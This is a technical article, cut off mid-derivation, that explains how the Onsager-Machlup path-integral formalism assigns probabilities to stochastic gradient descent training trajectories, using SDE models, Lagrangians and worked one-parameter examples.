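# Onsager-Machlup path integrals for training dynamics: how probable is a training trajectory?

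## Noisy training as a random path through parameter space

The Onsager-Machlup formalism is a method from statistical physics for calculating how probable a whole trajectory is when a system is subject to both a driving force and random noise. Lars Onsager and Stefan Machlup introduced it in 1953 to describe fluctuations in thermodynamic systems. It applies to machine learning because training a neural network is a similar process. The parameters move downhill on a loss function, but the random choice of training examples at each step adds noise, so two runs from the same starting point end with different parameters. The formalism gives each possible path a weight and adds up the weights to find the probability of getting from one parameter setting to another.

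### The update and its noise

Let the vector θ hold all the parameters of a network. Training lowers a loss L(θ), the average error over n training examples. Gradient descent computes the gradient ∇L over all n examples and moves the parameters by −η∇L, where η is the learning rate. With a large dataset each such step is expensive. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) therefore draws a random minibatch of B examples and uses the average gradient over those B alone. Veiga, Remizova and Macris (2024), in *Stochastic Gradient Flow Dynamics of Test Risk*, add and subtract the full gradient, which splits the update into a predictable part and a random one:

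θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇L(θₖ) − ηξₖ

The noise ξₖ is the minibatch gradient minus the full gradient. Its mean is zero because every example has the same chance of selection. Its covariance matrix C(θ) is the average of ξξᵀ over all possible minibatches. The diagonal entries of C measure how much the gradient for each parameter fluctuates, and the off-diagonal entries measure how the fluctuations for each pair of parameters vary together.

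Larger batches make C smaller. If SGD draws the B examples independently, so that repeats can occur, then C = C₁/B, where C₁(θ) is the covariance for a batch of one example, as Perko (2025) proves in *Modified Equations for Stochastic Optimization*. The typical size of the noise then falls as 1/√B, so a batch four times as large halves it. If the examples in a batch must all differ, the factor 1/B becomes (n−B)/(B(n−1)), the form in *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks* (2023). This factor is smaller because including one example leaves less room for the others, a slight negative correlation that *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) makes explicit. With 50,000 examples and batches of 128, the covariance is about a quarter of one percent lower than with independent draws. When B = n, a batch without repeats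 contains every example, so the noise disappears and SGD becomes gradient descent.

The covariance C already includes the effect of averaging over the batch. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) instead uses C for the single-example covariance and writes the batch size separately.

In general C depends on θ. The simplest case is constant noise of equal strength in all directions, C = σ²I. One exact example has a single parameter and loss (θ − xᵢ)²/2 on example i, so training estimates the mean x̄ of n numbers. The full gradient is θ − x̄. The noise is x̄ minus the batch mean for every θ, and its variance σ² is the variance of the data divided by B.

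### From steps to a differential equation

Let training time be t = kη after k steps, so that each step takes a time η. Without noise, the limit of very small steps is an ordinary differential equation, gradient flow:

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ)

One starting point gives one path. In the example of the mean, the distance from x̄ shrinks as exp(−t).

Brownian motion puts the randomness back. It is a continuous random path W(t) whose increments over separate stretches of time are independent of each other. Each increment is Gaussian with mean zero, and its variance in each component equals the length of the stretch. The standard model of SGD is the stochastic differential equation (SDE)

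dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √(ηC(θ)) dW

Over a short time dt, the parameters move by −∇L dt plus a Gaussian kick with covariance ηC dt. One step lasts dt = η, so its kick has covariance η²C, the same as the term −ηξₖ in the update. The η under the square root makes these covariances match. A unit of training time contains 1/η steps, so the accumulated covariance is about ηC, ignoring the drift's effect on it, and the random spread shrinks in proportion to √η.

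Li, Tai and E (2018) give this argument as a heuristic in *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I* and then turn it into theorems. They trace the model to two independent works from 2015, their own *Stochastic modified equations and adaptive stochastic gradient algorithms* and one by Mandt and colleagues that did its concrete analysis for constant noise.

### How accurate the SDE is

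The SDE cannot follow any particular training run. Minibatch draws drive the run, an unrelated Brownian motion drives the SDE, and a comparison path by path would mean little. Li and colleagues compare distributions. Fix a training time T and take any smooth test function g that grows no faster than a polynomial. The SDE is a weak approximation of order α if there is a constant K, independent of η, such that

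|E g(θₖ) − E g(θ(kη))| ≤ K η^α

for every step k up to T/η. The first average is over SGD runs and the second over solutions of the SDE. Since g can be any polynomial, the bound covers means, variances and higher moments.

Minibatch noise is usually not Gaussian, whereas the noise in the SDE always is, as Oprea, Li and Yang (2026) stress in *Stochastic Gradient Descent over P_2*. This difference does not matter at this level of accuracy, because the third moments of a single step are of size η³, and errors of that size over T/η steps add up to order η².

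The plain SDE and gradient flow, which has no noise, both have order 1. The variance of SGD is itself of order η, so leaving it out adds an error of order η, the same order as the SDE's other errors. *Error analysis for stochastic gradient optimization schemes using modified equations* (2024) concludes that the plain SDE is no more relevant than gradient flow for understanding the discrete scheme.

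That seems too harsh. Perko calculated the coefficient of η in the error and found that one part comes from any mismatch between the model's covariance and the true one, and the other from the finite length of the steps. An SDE with the correct C removes the first part, while gradient flow keeps both. In linear regression the SDE was usually closer to SGD, though the ranking depended on the batch size and on the kurtosis of the data features, a measure of how heavy their tails are. The SDE is also much better than gradient flow for questions about fluctuations. In the example of the mean, the long-run variance of SGD is exactly ησ²/(2−η), which at η = 0.1 is 0.0526σ². The SDE gives 0.05σ² and gradient flow gives zero.

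The error from the finite steps has a simple origin. During a time η, gradient flow moves the parameters by −η∇L + (η²/2)∇²L∇L, up to smaller terms, where ∇²L is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. A gradient step contains only the first term. An extra drift of −(η/2)∇²L∇L cancels the difference, and because ∇|∇L|² = 2∇²L∇L, this extra drift is itself minus the gradient of a function. The correction therefore amounts to a change of loss:

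L(θ) → L(θ) + (η/4)|∇L(θ)|²

With this modified loss in the drift and the same noise as before, the SDE has order 2. Li and colleagues prove this for sufficiently smooth losses whose single-example gradients satisfy a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast the gradients can change with θ. The added term penalises steep regions, and Huang and Deng describe it as an implicit regularisation that can bias training towards flatter parts of the loss surface.

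The error in the estimated mean is first order in η for the plain SDE and second order with the modified loss. At η = 0.1, ten steps bring training to t = 1 and multiply the average distance from x̄ by 0.9¹⁰ = 0.3487. The plain SDE gives exp(−1) = 0.3679, an error of 0.019. The modified loss raises the decay rate from 1 to 1.05 and gives 0.3499, an error of 0.0013. At η = 0.05 the errors are 0.0094 and 0.0003, so halving the learning rate cuts the plain SDE's error to about a half and the modified loss's error to about a quarter.

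The constant K in these guarantees depends on the test function, the number of parameters and T, and Li and colleagues did not try to make it tight. Oprea and colleagues note that in the classical theory the error bound grows exponentially with the final time. The bound also concerns absolute error, which can be large relative to the probability of a rare event. For example, a rare escape from a minimum might have probability exp(−0.2/η). At η = 0.01 this is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, while η² is 10⁻⁴, so an SDE could be wrong about that probability by a factor of a thousand and still satisfy the theorem. A separate argument is needed to show that the SDE gets rare events right.

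The theorems also require each minibatch to be a fresh, independent draw, but practitioners normally shuffle the dataset, work through it without repeats, and start again in a new epoch. The next step then depends on which examples remain as well as on θ, so the process in θ is no longer Markov (its future doesn't depend only on its present state). Perko points out that existing SDE theory does not cover this case, and proposes an equation in which the same Brownian path returns in every epoch, apart from a reshuffling of its increments. Perko proves that the equation's solutions converge for strongly convex losses and suitably decaying step sizes, but no one has yet rigorously proved that the equation approximates shuffled SGD. Training that passes over the data only once fits the independent-draw assumption better.

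### An evolving density, or weights on paths

Because the SDE is Markov, a single function, the transition probability p(θ′, t | θ), describes its random behaviour. This is the probability density of being at θ′ a time t later, given θ now. There are two ways to derive it.

The older route follows the density. Picture a very large number of runs that all start at θ, as a cloud in parameter space. The Fokker-Planck equation describes how the cloud moves and spreads. For constant noise C = σ²I it reads

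∂p/∂t = ∇·(p∇L) + (ησ²/2)∇²p

with derivatives taken at the end point θ′, and ∇²p here the Laplacian, the sum of the second derivatives of p. The first term carries the cloud downhill and the second widens it. If L rises steeply enough far away, the two effects come into balance and p settles to a density proportional to exp(−2L/(ησ²)). This is the Gibbs distribution of equilibrium physics at temperature ησ²/2. Since σ² is proportional to 1/B, the effective temperature of SGD scales as η/B. Huang and Deng attach several conditions to this rule: momentum brings in a further factor, and the scaling breaks down at large batch sizes. Real minibatch noise also varies with θ and with direction, and then the settled density is in general not a Gibbs distribution.

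The density describes where runs are at each moment, but not the paths they took to get there. An alternative, which Veiga and colleagues apply to SGD, gives each path from θ to θ′ a weight exp(−S/η), where the action S grows as the path departs from gradient flow. The sum of these weights over all paths is the transition probability. Both approaches give the same p, and neither can be solved exactly for a network with millions of parameters, but the sum over paths can be approximated at small η because the paths of least action dominate it.

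### Noise on purpose: Langevin training

Some training methods add Gaussian noise deliberately. In Langevin training the update is

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇L(θₖ) + √(2Tη) ζₖ

where ζₖ is a standard Gaussian vector and the user picks the temperature T (a different quantity from the training time above). *Transporting Baguettes With Minimal Action* (2025) gives the same rule for a physical particle in a potential, with the inverse temperature β = 1/T.

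The Langevin update looks like SGD with a different noise term, but its noise variance per step is proportional to η, whereas in SGD it is proportional to η². If the learning rate is halved and the training time stays the same, the random spread of SGD falls by a factor of √2, while that of Langevin training hardly changes. In the limit of small steps, SGD becomes gradient flow, but Langevin training keeps its noise and becomes the SDE dθ = −∇L dt + √(2T) dW. The small parameter in the path weight is therefore T, which the user can set independently of the step size.

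Langevin training with full gradients is also easier to analyze because its noise is Gaussian by construction, so the probability density of a discrete run is exactly a product of Gaussians. Results for Langevin dynamics apply to the SDE model of SGD with T = ησ²/2, but only where the minibatch noise covariance C is approximately σ²I.

### What Onsager and Machlup asked

*Minimum Dissipation Principle in Nonlinear Transport* (2015) contrasts Boltzmann's principle, which gives the probability of finding a system in a certain state at one moment, with Onsager and Machlup's formula for the probability of a succession of states as a system relaxes to equilibrium. According to *Non-equilibrium Onsager-Machlup theory* (2023), their main assumption was that thermodynamic variables fluctuate like the velocity of a Brownian particle. In this motion, called an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, a restoring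 force proportional to the displacement pulls the variable back, and Gaussian noise of constant strength disturbs it. *The large deviation approach to statistical mechanics* (2008) writes the restoring force on a single variable m as −am.

The SDE for the estimate of the mean is exactly this process, with a = 1. More generally, the 1953 theory fits training near a minimum, where the loss is close to quadratic and C is close to constant. The theory also requires a Markov process, and *Fluctuation-Dissipation* (2008) notes that it is hard to know whether one has included enough variables for that. With momentum, for example, θ alone is not enough because each step depends on the one before it, so the SDE that Li and colleagues derive for momentum tracks a velocity as well as θ.

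The drift of a neural network is not linear far from a minimum, so training needs the extension of the formalism to nonlinear systems, which *A Machine Learning Framework for Computing the Most Probable Paths* (Li, Duan and Liu, 2020) credits to Tisza and Manning. With this extension, Onsager and Machlup's 1953 question can be applied to a whole run: given the current parameters, how probable is it that training reaches some other setting by a certain time, and by what route? A run that moves from one minimum to another is impossible under gradient flow but has a small positive probability under the SDE. The path weights show how that probability is divided among the routes over the barrier.

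## From single updates to the probability of a whole trajectory

The weight of a path comes from the noise in its individual steps. Suppose the minibatch noise ξₖ is Gaussian. From a given θₖ, the next point θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇L(θₖ) − ηξₖ is then Gaussian too. Its mean is the point where gradient descent would land, and its covariance is η²C(θₖ). With constant noise C = σ²I and d parameters, the density of one step is

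p(θₖ₊₁ | θₖ) = (2πη²σ²)^(−d/2) exp(−|θₖ₊₁ − θₖ + η∇L(θₖ)|² / (2η²σ²))

The vector between the bars is the step's departure from gradient descent. The density is highest when this departure is zero and decreases as its squared length grows.

### Multiplying the steps

If SGD draws a fresh minibatch every time, the noise in one step is independent of the noise in the others. The density of a sequence θ₁, …, θ_N, given the start θ₀, is therefore the product of the N one-step densities. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents:

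p(θ₁, …, θ_N | θ₀) = (2πη²σ²)^(−dN/2) exp(−Σₖ |θₖ₊₁ − θₖ + η∇L(θₖ)|² / (2η²σ²))

This formula contains no approximation in η. It holds at any learning rate, as long as the noise is Gaussian.

A one-parameter example shows the magnitudes involved. The loss is L = θ²/2, so the gradient is θ. The learning rate is η = 0.1, the gradient noise has standard deviation 1, and training starts at θ = 1. Each update multiplies θ by 0.9 and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1. A step from θ to θ′ contributes −50(θ′ − 0.9θ)² to the exponent. Three possible two-step paths compare as follows.

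| Path | Departures | Exponent | Weight | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.9, 0.81 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 15.9 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.1 and 0.1 | −1 | 0.368 | 5.85 |
| 1, 1.1, 1.21 | 0.2 and 0.22 | −4.42 | 0.012 | 0.19 |

The gradient descent path requires no noise. Staying at 1 requires one standard deviation of noise at each step to cancel the gradient, which pulls θ down by 0.1. Climbing requires 2 standard deviations in the first step and 2.2 in the second, since the gradient is larger at 1.1.

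The last column is the weight times the normalising factor, which is 3.99 per step and 15.9 for two steps. This product is a probability density over pairs (θ₁, θ₂), so it can exceed 1, and the probability that a run follows any of these paths exactly is zero. To get a nonzero probability, we have to allow some tolerance around the path. The chance of landing within 0.005 of both 0.9 and 0.81 is about 15.9 × 0.01² = 0.0016, and the corresponding chance for the climbing path is about 0.00002. The ratio of the two is exp(4.42), or about 83, and it does not depend on the tolerance as long as the tolerance is small and the same for both paths.

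Because the exponent is a sum over steps, a computer can evaluate it for any recorded trajectory. *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (2025) uses such a sum, a discrete version of the Onsager-Machlup action, as a loss function to train a thermodynamic computer, which calculates with noisy physical dynamics, to classify images of handwritten digits. The method adjusts the computer's parameters to make it more likely to generate a chosen trajectory that imitates the activations of a neural network. *Path-probability gradients for optimizing force fields against dynamical observables* (2026) applies the same product of Gaussians to simulations of molecules. The recorded positions stay fixed while the forces vary, so the gradient of the log-probability needs no derivative through the trajectory. Such derivatives are useless in chaotic systems because small changes grow exponentially.

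For SGD, the weak point is the Gaussian assumption. A dataset has finitely many possible minibatches, so only finitely many points can follow a given θ, and strictly speaking the next point has no density. Even where a smooth density is a good approximation, it may be skewed. *Self-consistent formulations for stochastic nonlinear neuronal dynamics* (Stapmanns, Kühn and colleagues, 2020) derives the first correction for slightly skewed noise, which adds a cubic term and a linear term in the departure to the exponent. If the noise in the example had a skewness of 0.5, with the longer tail on the uphill side, the exponent of the climbing path would rise from −4.42 to about −3.92, making that path 1.65 times as likely, while the exponent of the gradient descent path would stay at zero. Errors in the shape of the noise therefore matter most for unlikely paths. Langevin training avoids this problem,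 and its formula has 2Tη in place of η²σ².

### Summing over the points in between

The transition probability concerns only the two ends of a path. To get from θ₀ to θ₂ in two steps, a run can pass through any θ₁, so one adds up the densities of all these routes:

p(θ₂ | θ₀) = ∫ p(θ₂ | θ₁) p(θ₁ | θ₀) dθ₁

If the process is Markov, applying the Chapman-Kolmogorov equation repeatedly gives the N-step transition probability as an integral, over the N − 1 intermediate points, of the product of N one-step densities.

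In the example, consider all the two-step paths that start at 1 and end at 1. If the point in between is m, the exponent is −50[(m − 0.9)² + (1 − 0.9m)²]. Its maximum is at m = 0.9945, where it equals −0.9972. The cheapest way to be back at 1 after two steps is thus to dip very slightly rather than to stand still. Away from this midpoint the exponent falls by 90.5(m − 0.9945)², and integrating that Gaussian over m gives a factor of 0.186. The transition density is

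15.9 × 0.186 × exp(−0.9972) = 1.09

A direct calculation gives the same result. After two steps θ is Gaussian with mean 0.81 and variance 0.01 + 0.81 × 0.01 = 0.0181, so its density at 1 is 1.09. Because the exponent is quadratic in m, the exponent of the whole sum is exactly that of the single best path, and the other paths affect only the factor in front. For a loss that isn't quadratic, this is true only approximately, when the noise is small.

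### Letting the time step shrink

In SGD, the learning rate η sets both the step length and the noise strength. A path integral requires separating these roles, because letting η go to zero would leave only gradient flow. We therefore keep η fixed as the noise strength in the SDE and divide the training time t into N slices of length Δt = t/N, which can be arbitrarily small. Over one slice, the parameters move by −∇L Δt plus Gaussian noise with covariance ησ²Δt I. Setting Δt = η recovers the SGD update.

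The exponent for the sliced path is

−(1/η) Σₖ (Δt / 2σ²) |(θₖ₊₁ − θₖ)/Δt + ∇L(θₖ)|²

For a smooth path, as Δt shrinks, the quotient becomes the velocity θ̇ and the sum becomes an integral over training time. That integral is the action:

S[θ] = ∫₀ᵗ Λ(θ, θ̇) ds, with Λ(θ, θ̇) = |θ̇ + ∇L(θ)|² / (2σ²)

The function Λ is the Lagrangian, the cost per unit of training time of moving with velocity θ̇ at the point θ. For a general covariance, (θ̇ + ∇L)ᵀC⁻¹(θ̇ + ∇L)/2 replaces it, which presupposes that C has an inverse. The transition probability becomes

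p(θ′, t | θ) = ∫ 𝒟θ exp(−S[θ]/η)

where the integral runs over all paths from θ to θ′. Veiga and colleagues derive this formula for SGD by the same slicing.

The path measure 𝒟θ stands for the integrals over the N − 1 intermediate points, together with the N normalising factors of the one-step densities. (Veiga and colleagues print N − 1 factors, one too few for N steps, but this does not affect their action.) The product of the normalising factors, (2πησ²Δt)^(−dN/2), has no finite limit as Δt → 0. *Identifying non-equilibrium fluctuations in Intracellular Motion Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) writes out the one-variable version, which diverges because each factor grows as 1/√Δt and the number of factors also grows.

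We can slice the example ever more finely while keeping the noise strength at η = 0.1 and the total time at t = 1. In the table, the average exponent is the mean over runs of the sliced equation, and the last column is the variance of θ after a very long time.

| Δt | Slices | Product of factors | Exponent for staying at 1 | Average exponent | Long-run variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 10⁶ | −5 | −5 | 0.0526 |
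| 0.05 | 20 | 10¹⁵ | −5 | −10 | 0.0513 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10¹¹⁰ | −5 | −50 | 0.0503 |
| limit 0 | infinite | infinite | −5 | −infinity | 0.05 |

Measurable quantities stay finite. Integrating over an intermediate point gives a factor proportional to √Δt, the size of the region where the exponent is not too negative. This factor offsets the growth of one normalising factor. In the two-step calculation, the integral over m contributed 0.186 and reduced the factor of 15.9 to 2.97. There is always one more normalising factor than there are integrals, and what remains after integrating normalises the final density.

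Papers differ in where they put the divergent product. *Statistical field theory for neural networks* (2019) includes it in the measure, as Veiga and colleagues do. Cugliandolo and Lecomte (2017), in *Rules of calculus in the path integral representation*, write it as a separate prefactor and point out that it is not generally moved into the action because it does not have the form of a time integral of a Lagrangian. Stapmanns and colleagues leave it out of the measure and divide by the constant that makes the total probability one. For constant noise, the choice does not affect relative path probabilities because the product is the same for every path. *Entropy production decomposition and fluctuation theorems under continuous feedback* (2026) notes that it also cancels in any ratio of path probabilities between dynamics with the same diffusion coefficients. If C varies with θ, the product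 contains det C at each point along the path, so it differs between paths.

A less obvious difficulty, shown in the column of average exponents, is that the exponent settles to a limit for a smooth path, such as staying at 1, but not for the paths that runs actually take. Each slice adds a random kick of standard deviation √(ησ²Δt), which corresponds to a speed proportional to 1/√Δt. In the example, that speed is 3.2 with Δt = 0.01 and 32 with Δt = 0.0001, compared with a drift of 1 at the starting point. Every slice contributes −1/2 to the exponent on average, so the action of a typical path becomes infinite as Δt goes to 0.

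Gradient flow has the greatest weight, but practically every run follows a rough path with a weight close to zero, because rough paths are enormously more numerous. *Timescales for stochastic barrier crossing* (Archer, Ala-Nissila and colleagues, 2025) describes the smooth paths of least action as the centre lines of tubes that contain the likely rough paths and narrow as the noise weakens. In this picture, exp(−S/η) describes the neighbourhood of a smooth path, and hardly any run has a well-defined velocity to put into Λ.

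The integral over paths is therefore shorthand. For calculations, Stapmanns and colleagues prescribe integrating over a finite number of time slices and then taking the limit. At a finite learning rate, the finite product with Δt = η is exact for SGD with Gaussian noise, while the path integral is exact for the SDE and only approximates SGD. In the example, the probability density at 1 after a time of 0.2 is 1.09 for two SGD updates and 1.15 for the SDE.

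Slicing time also requires choosing where in each slice to evaluate the gradient. SGD computes the gradient before it moves, so the gradient is evaluated at the start of the slice. This is the Itô convention, and it also keeps the change of variables simple. One can derive the path weight by starting from the probability of the noise and substituting the path for it, as Archer and colleagues do. This substitution usually introduces a Jacobian, a factor that accounts for the stretching of volumes. *Statistical field theory for neural networks* shows that the factor for each step is exactly 1 when the drift depends only on the starting point. If one uses the midpoint of the slice instead, the factors differ from 1, and their product adds a term with the derivative of the drift to the action. Both versions describe the same process, as long as one uses each action with the rules of its own convention.

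### The exact sum for a quadratic loss

With L = θ²/2 one can carry out the sum over all paths completely, for any number of steps. Suppose that θₖ is Gaussian with mean mₖ and variance vₖ. Integrating over θₖ in the Chapman-Kolmogorov equation gives another Gaussian, with

mₖ₊₁ = (1 − η)mₖ and vₖ₊₁ = (1 − η)²vₖ + η²σ²

Starting from a known θ₀, where the variance is zero, k steps give

mₖ = (1 − η)ᵏθ₀ and vₖ = [ησ²/(2 − η)] [1 − (1 − η)²ᵏ]

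With η = 0.1 and σ = 1 the variance is 0.01 after one step, 0.0181 after two and 0.0462 after ten. It levels off at 0.1/1.9 = 0.0526.

In continuous time the sum needs a different method. Kush, Mullins and colleagues (2026), in *Fluctuation–response relations from an emergent Z2 symmetry*, use one for a charged particle in a harmonic trap, and without the magnetic field and the rotating surroundings of their model it fits the example. Write θ(s) = e⁻ˢz(s), which removes the drift, because θ̇ + θ = e⁻ˢż. With σ = 1 the action becomes

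S = ½ ∫₀ᵗ e⁻²ˢ ż² ds

The path of least action keeps e⁻²ˢż constant. Choosing that constant so that the path runs from θ to θ′ in time t, and putting the result back into the action, gives

S = (θ′ − e⁻ᵗθ)² / (1 − e⁻²ᵗ)

Because the action is quadratic, the remaining paths contribute only a factor that does not depend on the endpoints, and we can find this factor by requiring the probabilities to sum to one. The transition probability is therefore a Gaussian with mean e⁻ᵗθ and variance (η/2)(1 − e⁻²ᵗ), which levels off at 0.05. Veiga and colleagues get the same variance by solving the linear SDE directly. The result also agrees with *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017), which models training near a minimum as an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process and finds a long-run variance proportional to the learning rate.

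The gap between 0.0526 and 0.05 comes entirely from the finite steps, and is small here only because the curvature of the loss is 1. For a loss hθ²/2 with curvature h, Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2020), in *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved that the long-run variance of SGD is ησ²/[h(2 − ηh)], whereas the SDE gives ησ²/(2h). The true variance is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − ηh/2), which is about 1.05 at ηh = 0.1, 2 at ηh = 1 and 20 at ηh = 1.9. At ηh = 2 the variance no longer converges. A network has many curvatures, so with a single learning rate the path integral can be accurate along the flat directions of a minimum and badly wrong along the steepest. Their result requires only a finite noise covariance, so non-Gaussian noise gives the same variance, although the shape of the distribution differs.

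Balsubramani (2026), in *Exact information accounting for SGD methods*, gives the long-run variance as ω²/[ηh(2 − ηh)], where ω² is the variance of the noise that each step adds to the parameters. For Langevin training, ω² is 2Tη, so the long-run variance is 2T/[h(2 − ηh)], which tends to T/h as the step size η goes to zero.

The sum over paths also works where there is no long-run distribution. At the top of a hill, with L = −θ²/2, each update multiplies θ by 1.1, so it multiplies the variance by 1.21 before adding new noise. Balsubramani finds the same growth along the downward directions of a saddle point. After ten steps the variance is 0.27, almost six times its value in the valley. The transition probability is still a Gaussian at every finite time, but it keeps spreading.

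## The Lagrangian of gradient descent with constant noise

With constant noise, C = σ²I, the cost of a path depends only on how its velocity compares with the gradient. Multiplying out the square in the Lagrangian Λ = |θ̇ + ∇L|²/(2σ²) gives

Λ = |θ̇|²/(2σ²) + |∇L|²/(2σ²) + θ̇·∇L/σ²

The kinetic term |θ̇|²/(2σ²) has the form of the kinetic energy of a particle with mass 1/σ². The gradient term |∇L|²/(2σ²) depends only on position. The cross term θ̇·∇L/σ² is positive when the path moves uphill and negative when it moves downhill. It is the only term that changes sign when the path is reversed.

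### Integrating the cross term

Along a smooth path, θ̇·∇L is the rate at which the loss changes, so its integral is the final loss minus the initial loss, whatever the route. But runs of the SDE are rough, and for them this is not quite right. If the parameters move by δ during a short slice of time Δt, the loss changes by

L(θ + δ) − L(θ) ≈ δ·∇L + ½ δᵀ(∇²L)δ

On a smooth path δ is proportional to Δt, so the second-order term is proportional to Δt² and disappears from the sum as the slices shrink. In a run of the SDE, each component of δ has a variance of ησ²Δt. The second-order term then averages (ησ²/2)ΔL Δt, where ΔL is the Laplacian of the loss (the trace of the Hessian). Added up over all the slices, this stays finite, while the random deviations from the average cancel. The result is Itô's formula:

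∇L·dθ = dL − (ησ²/2)ΔL dt

Substituting it into the action gives

S = [L(θ′) − L(θ)]/σ² + ∫₀ᵗ [|θ̇|²/(2σ²) + U(θ)] ds

with the effective potential

U(θ) = |∇L|²/(2σ²) − (η/2)ΔL

*Geometric Methods for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Duan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) splits the action in the same way. Archer and colleagues get the same Laplacian term from the midpoint convention, where the cross term is exactly the loss difference and the Laplacian comes from the Jacobian instead.

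In the weight exp(−S/η), the Laplacian term becomes a factor exp(½∫ΔL ds), which no longer contains η. This factor keeps the total probability at one. In the one-parameter example with L = θ²/2, η = 0.1 and σ = 1, ΔL is 1 everywhere, so the factor is exp(t/2). For a run that starts at the minimum, the probability density at the minimum after t = 10 is 1.78. A sum over paths with only the kinetic and gradient terms would give 0.012, because nearly all the probability would be lost.

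For a single smooth path, though, Itô's correction is absent, and the two forms of the action disagree. A path that stays at 1 for one unit of time has an action of 0.5 under the original Λ and 0.45 under the expanded form. According to *Gaussian approximations for transition paths in Brownian dynamics* (2016), the Onsager-Machlup functional differs from the Freidlin-Wentzell functional only by including the Laplacian term. Which functional to minimise depends on what "most probable" means, but for a fixed duration the two agree as η → 0.

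### What each term rewards

The endpoint term multiplies the weight by exp(−[L(θ′) − L(θ)]/(ησ²)). This gives more weight to paths that end at a low loss, but the factor is the same for every path between the same two points, so it doesn't affect their relative probabilities. Raja, Šípka and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Minimization Meets Generative Modeling*, omit the term when they search for likely paths between two shapes of a molecule. The rest of the action is the same for a path and its reverse, so the endpoint term alone determines how much more likely one is than the other.

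The kinetic term penalises speed. It adds at least ℓ²/(2σ²t) to the action of a path that travels between two points a distance ℓ apart in time t, and a path achieves this minimum by moving in a straight line at constant speed.

The gradient term adds to a path's action wherever the gradient is nonzero. It is zero at critical points, which include maxima and saddle points as well as minima. Gradient flow does not move at a critical point, so a path that stays there needs no noise. This is true even at a saddle, where the slightest push would send a run away, because a path's action depends only on the noise along that path.

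The Laplacian term distinguishes between critical points. It lowers the Lagrangian where ΔL is positive, as at a minimum with nonzero curvature, and raises it where ΔL is negative, as at a maximum. Raja and colleagues interpret the term as favouring convex regions, where the dynamics are more stable. This is fair in one dimension, but with several parameters only the sum of the curvatures matters. A saddle with curvatures 5 and −1 has ΔL = 4, so the term lowers the Lagrangian more there than at a minimum with curvatures 1 and 1. The term also lowers it more at sharp minima than at flat ones, but this does not mean that training tends towards sharp minima. Runs in a sharp valley stay closer to its floor, so a narrow tube around a path along the floor contains more of them.

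Pinski, Stuart and Theil (2018), in *Γ-Limit for Transition Paths of Maximal Probability*, computed paths that show both effects. They used a function of two parameters with three equally deep wells, at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two saddles at a height of 2/27 above them. One saddle lies between the well at the origin and each of the others. The task was to find the cheapest path from one saddle to the other in a fixed, long time. Without the Laplacian term, some of the computed paths spent nearly all their time on the two saddles. Others passed through the well at the origin, and these could divide their time between the well and the saddles almost arbitrarily at the same cost. With the Laplacian term, the paths through the well spent most of their time there, because ΔL is 4 in the well and 0 at the saddles. (The paper's summary describes the paths as minimising the integral of the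 Laplacian, but its formula subtracts that integral, so the paths seek out large values.)

The duration matters in this experiment because the Laplacian term adds to the exponent in proportion to the time spent, while a barrier contributes a fixed amount proportional to 1/η. Pinski and colleagues chose a duration proportional to 1/η, which makes the two comparable. The time needed for a single crossing is much shorter and grows only with the logarithm of 1/η, so the barrier dominates.

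### The equation of motion and its energy

The cheapest path between two points in a given time has the property that small changes to it, with both ends fixed, leave the action unchanged to first order. The calculus of variations turns this condition into the Euler-Lagrange equation, θ̈/σ² = ∇U, or written out

θ̈ = (∇²L)∇L − (ησ²/2)∇(ΔL)

This is Newton's equation for a particle in the potential −U. The sign is reversed because the action here adds U to the kinetic energy, whereas the action in ordinary mechanics subtracts the potential. The gradient term therefore makes every critical point of the loss a hilltop for the particle. To stay near one for long, the particle must arrive with almost exactly the speed that brings it to rest at the top.

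As in mechanics, there is a conserved energy:

E = |θ̇|²/(2σ²) − U(θ)

Its time derivative is θ̇·(θ̈/σ² − ∇U), which is zero by the equation of motion. The energy fixes the speed at each point, |θ̇| = σ√(2(E + U)). Dividing each short piece of the path by the speed and adding up gives the duration:

t = ∫ |dθ| / (σ√(2(E + U)))

Along a fixed route, a shorter travel time requires a higher energy. Archer and colleagues use this relation to estimate how soon a second well becomes visible in the density of particles that all start in the first well.

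In the one-parameter example, the Laplacian is constant, so it does not affect the path. The equation of motion is θ̈ = θ, whose solutions are combinations of eˢ and e⁻ˢ. If we leave out the constant Laplacian term, the energy is (θ̇² − θ²)/2. A path from the minimum at 0 up to 1 in time t follows θ(s) = sinh(s)/sinh(t). Its action depends on the time available as follows:

| Time allowed | Energy | Exponent −S/η |
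|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.84 | −15.8 |
| 1 | 0.362 | −11.6 |
| 2 | 0.038 | −10.2 |
| 3 | 0.005 | −10.02 |
| unlimited | 0 | −10 |

A path can also have negative energy, and then it never reaches the minimum. Suppose a run starts at 1 and must end at 1 after a time of 10. Staying at 1 throughout would give an exponent of −50. The most probable path slides down to 0.013, stays near the minimum for most of the time and climbs back at the end, with an exponent of −10. The descent and the wait contribute almost nothing to this exponent.

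For a neural network the equation of motion is much harder to use. For SGD, Veiga and colleagues impose a boundary condition at each end of the path, so a computer cannot simply integrate forward from the start. Duan and colleagues warn that the problem may have no solution, one solution or infinitely many, and that a solution makes the action stationary but may not minimise it. They also found the computed path extremely sensitive to the initial velocity. With their parameters, their nonlinear test model reduces to the same equation, θ̈ = θ. An error in the initial velocity therefore grows as sinh(t), by a factor of 11,000 at t = 10 and 240 million at t = 20, the longest time they tried.

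### Descent is free and ascent costs twice the rise

Gradient flow, θ̇ = −∇L, makes Λ zero at every moment, so its action is zero, the least possible.

To find the cheapest way up, complete the square with the opposite sign:

|θ̇ + ∇L|² = |θ̇ − ∇L|² + 4θ̇·∇L

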